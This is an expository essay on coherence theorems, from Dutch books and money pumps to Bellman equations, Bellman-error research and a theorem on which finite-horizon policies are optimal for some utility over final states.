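# Coherence theorems for reinforcement-learning agents: Dutch books, value functions and policies in Markov decision processes

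## What are a Dutch book, a money pump and a Markov decision process?

Coherence theorems are results in decision theory that connect inconsistency with loss. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes their common form: either an agent's beliefs or behaviour meet a stated standard of consistency, or the agent incurs a stated penalty. The familiar examples are Dutch book arguments, which start from the prices at which someone will bet, and money-pump arguments, which start from the exchanges someone will make. In both, that person loses money and gets nothing in return.

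Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Such an agent usually posts no prices and makes no trades. It has a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and often a value function, a table that estimates the future reward from each situation. Either could be inconsistent, but it is far from obvious in what sense, or what the agent would lose as a result. Answering these questions requires exact versions of the Dutch book and money pump arguments, and of the Markov decision process, the model used to state reinforcement learning problems.

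### Prices for bets

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own prices, that together lose money whatever happens. For example, suppose one ticket pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and another pays 1 if it does not. An agent prices the first at 0.7 and the second at 0.5, and will buy or sell either ticket at its price. If a bookmaker sells the agent both, the agent pays 1.2 and gets back 1, so it loses 0.2 whether or not it rains. If the prices were 0.3 and 0.5, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets for 0.8 and again gain 0.2. A price of 0.7 or 0.5 is reasonable on its own, but the agent avoids a sure loss only if its two prices add up to 1.

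According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing in his essay "Truth and Probability". Bruno de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, identified degrees of belief with betting prices and called them "coherent" only if they don't allow a Dutch book.

The general theorem covers any finite number of assets and outcomes. Write c = (c₁, …, cₙ) for the agent's prices for n assets. For each possible outcome j, write wⱼ for the payoff vector, the list of what the n assets pay in that outcome. A bookmaker picks stakes S = (S₁, …, Sₙ), the number of units of each asset that the agent buys, with a negative number where the agent sells. The agent pays S·c = S₁c₁ + … + Sₙcₙ for the package and receives S·wⱼ in outcome j. Exactly one of two things is then true:

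- There are probabilities pⱼ, none negative and summing to 1, such that c = Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ. Every price is the expected payoff of its asset.
- There are stakes S such that S·wⱼ < S·c for every j. The agent loses in every outcome.

The set of all weighted averages Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ is the convex hull of the payoff vectors. The convex hull of two points is the segment between them, and the convex hull of three points not in a line is the filled triangle with those points as corners. So prices are coherent exactly when the price vector lies in the convex hull of the payoff vectors.

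*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), a blog post that credits the method to de Finetti, proves both halves with the same picture. If c lies in the hull, then S·c is a weighted average of the payoffs S·wⱼ, so it cannot exceed all of them, and no stakes S make the agent lose in every outcome. If c lies outside, let c\* be the point of the hull closest to c and set S = c − c\*. No payoff vector lies further in the direction of S than c\*, since otherwise the hull would contain a point closer to c. Hence S·wⱼ ≤ S·c\* for every j, and the agent loses at least S·(c − c\*), which is the squared distance from c to the hull.

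In the rain example, the payoff vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The point of the segment closest to (0.7, 0.5) is (0.6, 0.4), which gives stakes of 0.1 on each ticket. The agent pays 0.12 and receives 0.1, so it loses 0.02, which is the squared distance between the two points. Multiplying the stakes by ten gives one whole ticket of each kind and the loss of 0.2 found above. De Finetti made the same point in a passage that *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018) quotes, where he says that an expectation is coherent if and only if no hyperplane separates it from the possible points. Here the line of price pairs that add up to 1.1 separates the agent's prices from both payoff vectors.

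The proof does not require payoffs of 0 or 1. *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (2023) follows de Finetti's extension from bets on events to any bounded random quantity, whose "prevision" is its fair price. A price above the highest possible payoff, for instance, is incoherent. The same paper connects incoherence with arbitrage, which is a riskless profit. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) presents de Finetti's theorem and the fundamental theorem of asset pricing as a single finite-dimensional result that can be interpreted in terms of beliefs or market prices. The extension to random quantities is useful for reinforcement learning because a value function assigns numbers to uncertain payoffs of any size, not only to yes-or-no events.

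The Dutch book theorem does not by itself show that a rational agent ought to have coherent degrees of belief. That argument also assumes that degrees of belief are linked to acceptable prices, that the price of a package equals the sum of the prices of its parts, and that exposure to a sure loss is a defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects objections to the argument. An incoherent agent can decline to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker. Reversing the bets also turns the sure loss into a sure gain: an agent who *sells* both rain tickets receives 1.2 and pays out 1. Alan Hájek, who raised this last objection under the name "Czech book", also showed how to repair the argument, by letting the agent accept bets that look favourable as well as bets that look fair. A converse theorem, proved by John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman in 1955, supports the argument by showing that coherent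 prices never permit a Dutch book of finitely many such bets. The objections count against any prediction that incoherent agents go broke, but less against the interpretation that Ramsey and de Finetti favoured, in which incoherence is a kind of inconsistency. The agent in the example is inconsistent in that it has put a price of 1.2 on a guaranteed payment of 1.

### Preferences that run in a circle

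A money pump need not involve probabilities. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the method, opens with an academic who must choose among three contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C because one step up in rank matters more to her than $500, but she prefers C to A because two steps matter less to her than $1,000. She starts with A. The dean offers to exchange A for C, then C for B, and then B for A, charging $20 each time. She accepts every offer and ends up with A again and $60 less, and the dean can then repeat the same offers.

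The argument needs the fee because someone who preferred C to A but would never pay for the switch could go round the circle forever without losing money. The book therefore assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another does so by some margin, however small. One such margin in the circle is enough. In Arbital's version, which uses three pizza toppings, the agent pays a penny for one switch and makes the other two for free.

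A more serious weakness is that the academic never looks ahead. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance, and only the last carries a fee. She can then reason backwards from the third offer, where she would pay to swap B for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A less the fee, while declining it would leave her with C, which she prefers. Since she will decline the second offer, the first is a choice between C and A. She takes C, declines the second offer, and pays nothing.

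Foresight protects her from this pump, but not from one that makes the offers in a different order. The dean first offers to let her keep A for good in return for the fee. If she refuses, he offers B in exchange for A, and if she refuses that, he offers C in exchange for A. She would accept the last offer, so the second is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first is therefore a choice between A less the fee and B, so she pays the fee to keep A, though she could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

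Much of this reasoning relies on two assumptions. The book assumes that a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on past offers. It also limits what counts as an outcome. If "A less the fee, when I could have kept A" were a separate outcome, the academic could rank it below B and refuse to pay. But without any limit on such descriptions, no sequence of choices would count as irrational, because any sequence could be made rational by describing the outcomes more finely. The book therefore treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. This rule is reasonable, but it means the money-pump argument requires a prior judgement about what an agent may sensibly care about.

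### Axioms and penalties

Circular preferences break one of the axioms in the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which concerns preferences over lotteries, that is, probability distributions over outcomes. The four axioms are:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
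- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance p of Y, for any p above 0 and below 1, when the remaining chance brings the same lottery Z in both cases.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. This is a representation theorem, meaning that it proves conditions on preferences equivalent to the existence of a numerical function. It does not imply that an agent that violates independence will ever lose money or face any other penalty.

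An exploitation argument supplies the penalty by arguing that whoever violates the axiom will, in some possible situation, pay for something they could have had for free. Its conclusion depends on premises about trading, foresight and what counts as an outcome. *Money-Pump Arguments* claims to give compelling pumps for the first three axioms, but only something that is almost a pump for continuity. Arbital lists both the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Dutch book arguments as coherence theorems, a usage that critics dispute. Unlike the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the Dutch book theorem does prove a loss, but it constrains the agent's prices for bets and has no bearing on whether its preferences among other things are complete or transitive.

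Representation theorems also differ in what they assume. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the probabilities are known and derive utilities. Leonard Savage later derived both from preferences alone. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the rewards are known and derive the probabilities. Their agent faces contracts, each a list of the rewards it would bring under each of m possible events, and must judge every contract acceptable, rejectable or both. A contract is acceptable exactly when the same contract with all signs reversed is rejectable. Sums and positive multiples of acceptable contracts are acceptable, as is any contract that cannot lose. A contract that loses under every event is not acceptable. These conditions imply that a plane through the origin separates the contracts the agent accepts from those it rejects. The coefficients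 of the plane, scaled to sum to 1, are the agent's implicit probabilities. The result requires the agent to judge every contract, though Sunehag and Hutter grant that an agent with a single task may need only rough qualitative beliefs.

### States, actions and values

A Markov decision process, or MDP, has a set of states, a set of actions available in each, and transition probabilities P(s'|s,a), the chance that the next state is s' when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and Kakade, 2019), a draft textbook, includes in its definition a reward r(s,a), a number earned at each step for taking action a in state s. If the process ends at a fixed time T, there can also be a final-state utility u(s), a number for each state in which it may end.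 A policy gives an action for each state and time or, in the most general case, for each history of states and actions.

An agent in a corridor of three squares (left, middle and right) has two steps to take. At each step it can stay put, which always succeeds and gives a per-step reward of 0, or try to move to a neighbouring square, which gives a reward of −1 and succeeds with probability 0.8. If the move fails, the agent remains where it was. The final-state utility is 10 if the agent ends on the right square and 0 if it ends anywhere else.

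The value function V(s,t) is the expected total still attainable from state s at time t. It satisfies the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s,t) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) V(s',t+1) ],  with V(s,T) = u(s).

The value of a state is what the best action earns now plus the average value of where it leads. One solves the equation from the last step backwards, much as the academic reasoned about the dean's offers. From the middle square with one step left, a move to the right has an expected return of −1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 7, while staying returns 0, so the value is 7. With two steps left, the same move returns −1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.4, because a failed attempt leaves time for another. The full solution is:

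| Square | Two steps left (t = 0) | One step left (t = 1) | End (t = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4.6, move right | 0, stay | 0 |
| Middle | 8.4, move right | 7, move right | 0 |
| Right | 10, stay | 10, stay | 10 |

The best action on the left square depends on how many steps remain. The agent can reach the right square with two steps remaining but not with one, when moving would only reduce its total reward by 1. If the per-step reward did not penalize moving, an agent on the left square with one step remaining would have no reason to prefer either action.

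The number inside the square brackets of the equation is the action value Q(s,a), the return from taking action a in state s and then continuing as planned. For the middle square at the start, it is 8.4 for moving right, 7 for staying and 0.4 for moving left. Policies that are not the best also have values. For example, "always stay" has the values 0, 0 and 10 for the three squares at every time. These values satisfy a weaker version of the equation, in which the policy's own action replaces the maximum. Agarwal and colleagues call the weaker version the Bellman consistency equations and the original the Bellman optimality equations.

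Their textbook mostly treats processes with no last step. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, which is below 1, for every step of delay, and multiply the total by 1 − γ to keep values between 0 and 1. In one example, an agent on a grid earns a reward of 1 on reaching a goal. A square d steps from the goal has the value (1 − γ)γᵈ, so the best policy is to take the shortest path. For this setting they prove that a table of action values satisfies the optimality equation at every state and action exactly when it contains the best attainable values. The equation covers only one step of the process, so checking it at every state and action is enough to verify the whole table.

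That check resembles de Finetti's. In the corridor, the agent in the middle with two steps left gives up 1 for a prospect worth 10 or 7. The prospect's value of 9.4 is a weighted average of the two, just as a coherent price is a weighted average of payoffs. However, the Dutch book theorem requires only that some set of probabilities justify the prices, whereas the Bellman equation uses the particular probabilities that the process supplies, 0.8 and 0.2. The Bellman equation also contains a maximum over actions, which has no equivalent in a bettor's price list. Two questions remain about an agent that acts instead of betting. Is the counterpart of a consistent price a property of the agent's value function, of its policy, or of how the two fit together? And what happens to that consistency when the transition probabilities are not given, either to an observer who judges the agent or to the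 agent itself?

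## When is a value function consistent if the transition probabilities are known?

John Wentworth answered this question for a simple case in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, an April 2024 forum post. In his setting, each action has only one possible outcome, and only the final state matters. He compares a value function to a cache, a store of results that a program looks up instead of recomputing. Some errors in a cache can be detected without redoing the whole computation.

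### A cache with a wrong entry

Wentworth begins with a program that computes the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. Suppose a fault overwrites the 8 with 11. Anyone can tell from the entries 3, 5 and 11 that something is wrong, because 3 + 5 is not 11, but not which entry is wrong, since the 3 might have replaced a 6. The later entries point to the 11, which also breaks the sums for 13 and 21.

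Wentworth calls a cache coherent if all such local relations hold. Together with the two starting entries, these relations determine all the other entries. Different starting entries can give a different coherent cache, such as 2, 1, 3, 4, 7, 11.

His next example is a game that involves choices. The player has a whole number between 0 and 99 and ten turns to change it. On each turn the player picks one of four operations:

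- Double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise do nothing.
- Add 2.
- Subtract 1.
- Halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

An operation that would take the number below 0 or above 99 leaves it unchanged. Each number has a utility, and only the final number's utility counts. V(n,t) is the highest final utility the player can still reach when the number is n after t turns. For instance, if each number's utility equals the number itself, 97 has the value 99 with one turn left, because the player can add 2.

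Trying every sequence of ten operations from a single starting number would mean about a million sequences. A program with a cache can instead work backwards from the end and take one maximum over four entries for each number and turn, which makes 1,000 maxima for the whole game. From 23, the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. A coherent cache therefore satisfies

V(23,5) = max[ V(23,6), V(25,6), V(22,6), V(70,6) ],

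and a similar equation for every other number and turn. A player with a coherent cache can play perfectly by looking one turn ahead and choosing the operation that leads to the highest entry.

### Why the test does not depend on the goal

The utilities do not appear in this equation. They determine only the 100 entries for the end of the game, where V(n,10) = u(n), and the 1,000 equations then determine the other 1,000 entries. Different utilities would change the numbers in the cache but not the equations. Wentworth concludes that the coherence conditions are a property of the environment, not of the agent's goal.

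An observer who knows the rules of the game but not the player's goal can therefore test the player's value function. If every equation holds, the observer can also infer the goal from the values assigned to the final states. The test can rule out value functions only because the player receives no rewards before the end of the game. If each step could have its own reward, some choice of rewards would make any value function consistent.

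Wentworth's post deals with neither chance nor approximation. Chance is easy to add when the transition probabilities are known. The condition then becomes

V(s,t) = maxₐ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) V(s',t+1)  for every state s and every time t before the last.

This is the previous section's Bellman equation without the reward term, called the *zero-reward Bellman equation*. A value function is coherent if it satisfies this equation at every state and every time before T. Each coherent value function gives the best attainable values for exactly one final-state utility, which is given by its own values at time T.

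### What one wrong entry costs

A variant of the corridor from the previous section shows how an incoherent value function can lead to a loss. Moves still succeed with probability 0.8, but they are now free, the agent has three steps, and the final-state utility is 6 on the left square, 0 in the middle and 10 on the right. The coherent value function and the best actions are:

| Square | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | End (t = 3) |
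|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 9.2, move right | 7.6, move right | 6, stay | 6 |
| Middle | 9.92, move right | 9.6, move right | 8, move right | 0 |
| Right | 10, stay | 10, stay | 10, stay | 10 |

Replacing the 6 for the left square at t = 2 with 12 makes three of the nine equations fail. The equation for that entry gives 6. At t = 1, staying on the left square now appears to be worth 12, but the table has 7.6. Moving left from the middle appears to be worth 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 8 = 11.2, but the table has 9.6. The other six equations still hold because they do not contain the wrong entry.

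Suppose an agent starts on the left and always takes the action with the highest expected entry. It first tries to move right, as it should, and reaches the middle with probability 0.8. There it should continue to the right, for an expected utility of 9.6, but it turns back because of the false entry of 12. If the move back succeeds, the agent ends with 6. If it fails, the agent has one attempt left to reach the right square, with an expected utility of 8. Turning back therefore has an expected utility of only 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4. With probability 0.2 the first move fails, and the agent then stays on the left for 6, although trying again would have an expected utility of 7.6. Its overall expected utility is 0.8 × 6.4 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.32, which is 2.88 less than the 9.2 it could have had. An agent that starts on the right square loses nothing, because it never consults the wrong entry.

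Some wrong entries do not make the agent's behaviour worse, wherever it starts. If the 12 were at t = 2 in the row for the right square instead, three equations would again fail, but the agent would make the same choices as with the correct table. A failed test proves that the numbers are not the best attainable values for any final-state utility. The behaviour is worse than optimal only if the errors change which action looks best. Wentworth's statement that a system whose values fail the test does not maximise any final-state utility is therefore too strong as a claim about the system's behaviour.

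### How small errors add up

Learned values are rarely exact. Wentworth expected his argument to "weaken well" when the equations hold only approximately, but he did not work this out. One direction of the approximate version can be proved with just two short inductions.

Suppose that the entries for the last time are exact, so V(s,T) = u(s), and that every earlier entry differs by at most ε from the right-hand side of its zero-reward Bellman equation. Let V\* be the coherent value function with the same final entries. Then V(s,t) differs from V\*(s,t) by at most (T − t)ε:

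- At time T the difference is zero.
- Suppose that the entries for time t + 1 are off by at most (T − t − 1)ε. A weighted average of these entries is off by no more than that, and neither is the maximum of several such averages.
- The entry for time t adds at most ε of its own, which brings the total to (T − t)ε.

The same reasoning applies to the policy that follows V. Let W(s,t) be the expected final utility that this policy achieves. The policy takes the action that attains the maximum in the equation, so V(s,t) is within ε of the average of V(s',t+1) under that action. W(s,t) is exactly the average of W(s',t+1) under the same action. Working backwards again, V and W differ by at most (T − t)ε. Since V is also within (T − t)ε of V\*, the policy's expected utility falls short of V\* by at most 2(T − t)ε.

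The loss bound can be slightly tighter. The agent's choice at time t depends only on entries for t + 1, which are off by at most (T − t − 1)ε, so the loss is at most 2(T − t − 1)ε. With one step left, the agent compares exact utilities and loses nothing. In the ten-turn game, if every equation is off by at most 0.5, the starting values are off by at most 5 and the player loses at most 9.

An agent can lose as much as the bound allows. Suppose it must choose between two roads, with no further choices on either. If each entry exceeds the next by ε on the worse road and falls short of the next by ε on the better road, then roads whose true values differ by 2(T − 1)ε look equally good at the start, and the agent may take the worse one. The loss is usually much smaller. In the corridor, the largest violation is 6, so the bound at the start is 24, which is more than the whole range of utilities,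 but the actual loss is 2.88.

Conversely, if every entry is within δ of V\*, no equation can be off by more than 2δ. A large violation therefore proves that some value is inaccurate, but not that the agent will choose badly.

### Why a small average error is not enough

The bounds above require every equation to be nearly right, but researchers usually have only an average error over some dataset. The *Bellman error* is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, and the *value error* is the difference between an entry and the true value. The Bellman error is attractive because researchers can try to measure it without knowing the true values.

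In the number game, the average Bellman error can be much smaller than the error in the values. If we add 50 to every entry except those for the end of the game, both sides rise equally in 900 of the 1,000 equations, so these still hold. The 100 equations for the last turn are off by 50. The average Bellman error is then only 5, although all 1,000 altered entries are wrong by 50. An average can also hide a single bad entry among a million good ones, and the agent will still lose something if its path leads to that entry.

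Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* for processes with per-step rewards and a discount factor γ. They considered the values of a fixed policy, so their Bellman equation has no maximum over actions. The Bellman error at one point then equals the value error there minus γ times the average value error at the next, so value errors in the same direction largely cancel. If γ is 0.99 and every value is too high by 1, the Bellman error is only 0.01. If each value is instead too high or too low by 1 at random, the value errors are just as large, but the average absolute Bellman error is about 1.

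They also proved a counterpart of the finite-horizon bound, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of the number of remaining steps. If C is the largest Bellman error, the largest value error lies between C/(1 + γ) and C/(1 − γ). The same limits hold for averages over the states and actions that the policy visits. For example, if γ is 0.99 and the average Bellman error is 1, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

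Even these limits no longer hold when data is missing. In their smallest example, no state ever yields a reward, so all true values are zero, and the dataset contains only the transition from one state to the next. If the first state has the value C and the next has C/γ, the only equation that can be checked holds exactly for any C. The Fibonacci cache has the same weakness if its two starting entries are missing, because the local relations alone do not determine the numbers.

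To see whether this happens in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues used two methods to train value functions for expert policies that control simulated robots. *Bellman residual minimisation* directly reduces the Bellman error on the dataset. *Fitted Q-evaluation* holds the values on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation fixed for a while, fits the left-hand side to them, and then repeats with the new values. The training data came either from the expert policy or from versions of it with added noise. For two of the five robots, the table gives the mean squared Bellman error and the value error as a fraction of the average true value.

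| Method and data | HalfCheetah: Bellman error | HalfCheetah: value error | Humanoid: Bellman error | Humanoid: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual minimisation, expert data | 0.96 | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Residual minimisation, noisiest data | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, expert data | 38.96 | 0.03 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, noisiest data | 144.04 | 0.25 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

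On the noisiest data, residual minimisation had much lower Bellman errors than the other method but less accurate values. Its Bellman error also fell as its values got worse. The simulator is deterministic, so random transitions can't explain these results. The Bellman error can still be useful, since on data from the expert policy it correlated strongly with the value error among value functions produced by the same method.

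In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) defended the Bellman error as a way to choose among trained value functions. They argued that earlier failures had three possible causes: inaccurate estimates of the error, too little variety in the data, and candidates that were all poor. They proved that if every state–action pair makes up at least a fraction ψ of the data and the root mean squared Bellman error is at most ε, the policy loses at most 2ε/(ψ(1 − γ)²). The constant multiplying ε can be very large, reaching 20 million when ψ is 0.001 and γ is 0.99.

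Their point about inaccurate estimates shows why it matters that the transition probabilities are known. Someone who knows them can compute the average on the right-hand side of the equation, but a dataset typically contains only one sampled next state for each transition. In the corridor, the middle square is worth 8 with one step left, but each attempt to move right ends at 10 or at 0. The mean squared difference is 0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 8² = 16, even though the value of 8 is correct. Zitovsky and colleagues prove that this excess equals the average variance of the sampled right-hand side. They therefore train a second model to predict the average of the right-hand side and compare the values with those predictions. Their method did well on tasks that included Atari games, where some rival methods did no better than chance.

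Later work mostly accepts the warning and looks for better measures. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) repeats that no one can estimate the Bellman error from data without further assumptions. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) finds that selecting policies by Bellman error generally requires stricter conditions than estimating their returns, though selection by Bellman error is easier to tune in practice. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) multiplies the error by a test function before averaging, rather than squaring it, so single samples can estimate the average correctly. It searches for the test function that reveals the largest violation.

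*Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) corrects a value function after training so that the errors average out among states with the same predicted value. The correction cannot separate states that the original model wrongly gave the same value. Most of this theory concerns fixed policies. According to *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026), the version that coherence requires, which takes a maximum over actions, still lacks a deeper analysis.

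### How learning makes values inconsistent

Wentworth suggests that learned values become incoherent because chance events reinforce the wrong things. His example is a person who hears that spreading some message is very important and comes to value spreading it for its own sake, whether or not it serves their final goals. But an algorithm can also produce inconsistent values systematically, without such accidents.

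Q-learning is a standard algorithm for learning action values from experience. After each transition, it moves Q(s,a) towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. With a separate table entry for every state and action, and enough exploration, it converges to the correct values. Large problems require a function with fewer parameters than the table would have entries, such as a neural network, so changing one value also changes others.

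In *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018), Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier identified an error caused by this limitation, which they called *delusional bias*. Each update is calculated as if the agent will take the action with the highest estimated value in the next state. If no single setting of the parameters would make the agent take all the actions that different updates relied on, the learned values describe a policy that the agent cannot follow.

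Their main example has four states in a row, s₁ to s₄, and two actions. Action a₂ moves to the next state and, in s₄, ends the process with a reward of 2. Action a₁ ends the process in every state except s₁. In s₁, it gives a reward of 0.3, then leads to s₄ with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends the process. All other rewards are zero, so the best plan is to take a₂ everywhere, for a total of 2.

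The learned function has only two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. The value of a₂ is 0.8θ₁ in s₂ and −θ₁ in s₃, while the value of a₁ is 0 in both. Taking a₂ in s₂ therefore requires a positive θ₁ and taking it in s₃ requires a negative one, so no policy that the function can represent does both. The best representable policy takes a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₄, and earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

Q-learning does not find this policy either. When θ₁ is negative, a₂ looks good in s₃, which raises the target for a₂ in s₂. But the value of a₂ in s₂ can rise only if θ₁ increases, and that makes a₂ look worse in s₃ and s₄. The updates settle at values in s₄ of about 0.235 for a₂, whose true value there is 2, and 0.279 for a₁. The agent therefore takes a₁ in s₁ and s₄ and earns only 0.3. The function can represent the better policy, so its limited capacity does not fully explain the failure. Q-learning also fails because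 it combines values that rest on incompatible choices.

To fix this, Lu and colleagues store several values for each state and action, together with the parameter settings that would justify each one. An update combines two values only if some setting justifies both. They prove that this procedure finds the best representable policy when each state and action has its own record. The number of records can grow quickly, so they suggest only heuristics for large problems. *ConQUR* (2020) later proposed a method to reduce the bias in deep Q-learning, which uses neural networks.

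Convergence remains difficult even for a function with a single parameter. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) distinguishes three cases for such a function. Learning is stable in only one of them if the agent explores without regard to its current estimates, for instance by tossing a coin. It is stable in all three with a suitable exploration policy that favours actions with high estimates.

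### Penalising violations of order

Zhang, Fang and Lan (2026), in *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes*, try to make learned values more consistent during training. From each batch of experience, their method derives comparisons of the form "u should be worth at least as much as v". It adds these to a graph in order of confidence and skips any that would complete a cycle. For each comparison in the graph, if v's value plus a small margin exceeds u's, the training objective includes the square of the excess as a penalty. A separate part of the method looks for symmetries, such as a maze and its mirror image, and encourages equal values for equivalent situations.

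This penalty is much weaker than a test of coherence. A value function assigns each state a number, so it cannot rank three states in a cycle. Cycles occur only among the comparisons derived from noisy updates. The method therefore filters the training signal, and a value function can satisfy every remaining comparison while violating the Bellman equation at every state. The paper does state a theorem that the penalty reduces the Bellman error, but the proof assumes that correcting violated comparisons moves the values in a direction that reduces this error.

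The experiments cover the pole-balancing task Cartpole, a grid with rotations and reflections, a maze-like task in which the meanings of six buttons change between episodes, and five Atari games. One further task, the Noisy-RPS Chain, tests order directly. It has ten states on the way to a goal, with random detours through three states whose rewards follow the circle of rock, paper and scissors. The baselines include Rainbow, an established extension of deep Q-learning. The final returns on six of the nine tasks, where higher is better, were:

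| Task | Full method | Order penalty only | Symmetry only | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-RPS Chain | 21.60 | 20.9 | 20.7 | 20.70 |
| Cartpole | 321.9 | 271.8 | 292.6 | 9.8 |
| Grid with symmetries | −136.7 | −153.2 | −144.3 | −190.3 |
| Changing buttons | 3.70 | 2.78 | 2.21 | 1.60 |
| Asterix (Atari) | 368.2 | 309.2 | 310.8 | 161.6 |
| Space Invaders (Atari) | 101.5 | 98.3 | 77.2 | 59.5 |

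The full method has the best final return on all six tasks, but some of the baseline results are implausible. Rainbow's return of 9.8 on Cartpole, an easy task, means the pole fell after about ten steps, so Rainbow had learned almost nothing. On the Noisy-RPS Chain, the paper reports a final return of 20.70 for Rainbow but an area of zero under its learning curve, which is hard to reconcile. The order penalty seems to help most in Space Invaders, where using it by itself gives nearly the same return as the full method. On the task that Zhang and colleagues built to contain cycles, it beats Rainbow by only 0.2 points, or about 1 per cent.

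## Which policies cannot be explained by any goal over final states?

Many agents have no table of values that an observer could check. If the observer knows what the agent would do in each situation, they can still ask whether any coherent value function would lead to the same choices. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a forum post by Wentworth and David Lorell (August 2024), answers this question for a simple class of processes. In these processes, each action has one certain outcome, the process ends at a fixed time T, and the agent receives no reward before then. The agent's choice may depend on the current state and the time, but not on earlier states.

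If all final states have the same utility, every policy is optimal, so a constant utility explains nothing. A policy is therefore called *coherent* if it is optimal for some non-constant utility over final states. It must be optimal from every state and time, including those the agent would never reach by following the policy.

### Policies that only indifference explains

In the post's main example, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, but it always stays where it is. If it starts in state X, it ends in X when it could have ended anywhere, so no state can have higher utility than X. The same argument applies to every other starting state, so all states must have the same utility.

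The argument also works when the agent has less freedom of movement. In the corridor of three squares, where moves are free and always succeed, an agent that never moves must value left at least as much as middle and middle at least as much as left. The same holds for middle and right, so the agent must value all three equally. But if the agent can only move right, never moving is coherent, because an agent that ranks left above middle and middle above right should stay wherever it is.

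*Coherence of Caches and Agents* has an example with a cycle. An agent with a cookie exchanges it for a carrot, an agent with a carrot exchanges it for a pizza, and an agent with a pizza exchanges it for a cookie. Each time, the agent could have kept what it had. If the process ends after one exchange, the choices require

u(carrot) ≥ u(cookie), u(pizza) ≥ u(carrot) and u(cookie) ≥ u(pizza),

so all three utilities are equal. The cycle has the same form as the academic's preferences among her three contracts, but nobody offers the agent a trade or charges it a fee.

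Wentworth gave an even shorter cycle in the comments on *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (2024), a post by Dylan Xu, Richard Ngo and Martín Soto. The agent moves from A to B when it could have stayed in A, and from B to A when it could have stayed in B. If it makes these choices on the last step, A and B must have the same utility.

Such moves are evidence of indifference only if they affect where the agent ends up. Suppose the agent moves from A to B and from B to A with two steps left, but always goes to A on the last step. It then ends in A wherever it starts, and any utility that favours A explains the whole policy. The early moves don't affect the outcome because the agent can still reach A afterwards.

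### A graph of what the policy chooses

One can test any policy of this kind by drawing a graph whose nodes are all the final states that the agent can reach from some earlier point. For each state s and time t before T, let R(s,t) be the set of final states that the agent can still reach, and let F(s,t) be the one it reaches by following its policy. The graph has an arrow from F(s,t) to every other state in R(s,t). An arrow from x to y means that, from some point, the agent ends in x when it could have ended in y. This is a *revealed preference* for x over y, though it may be a weak one.

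A graph is *strongly connected* if one can get from any node to any other by following arrows. The theorem then takes a short form: **a policy is coherent exactly when its graph is not strongly connected.** The proof has three steps:

- Because outcomes are certain, the best attainable utility from s at time t is the highest u in R(s,t). The policy is therefore optimal for u exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every arrow from x to y.
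- Suppose that the graph is strongly connected and the policy is optimal for u. Utility never rises along an arrow. For any two nodes x and y, there is a route from x to y, so u(x) ≥ u(y), and a route back, so u(y) ≥ u(x). Hence u is constant, and the policy is not coherent.
- Suppose that the graph is not strongly connected. Then it has two nodes a and b with no route from a to b. Assign a utility of 0 to a and to every node that one can reach from a, and a utility of 1 to all other nodes, including b. No arrow leads from a node with utility 0 to a node with utility 1, so the policy is optimal for this utility, which is not constant.

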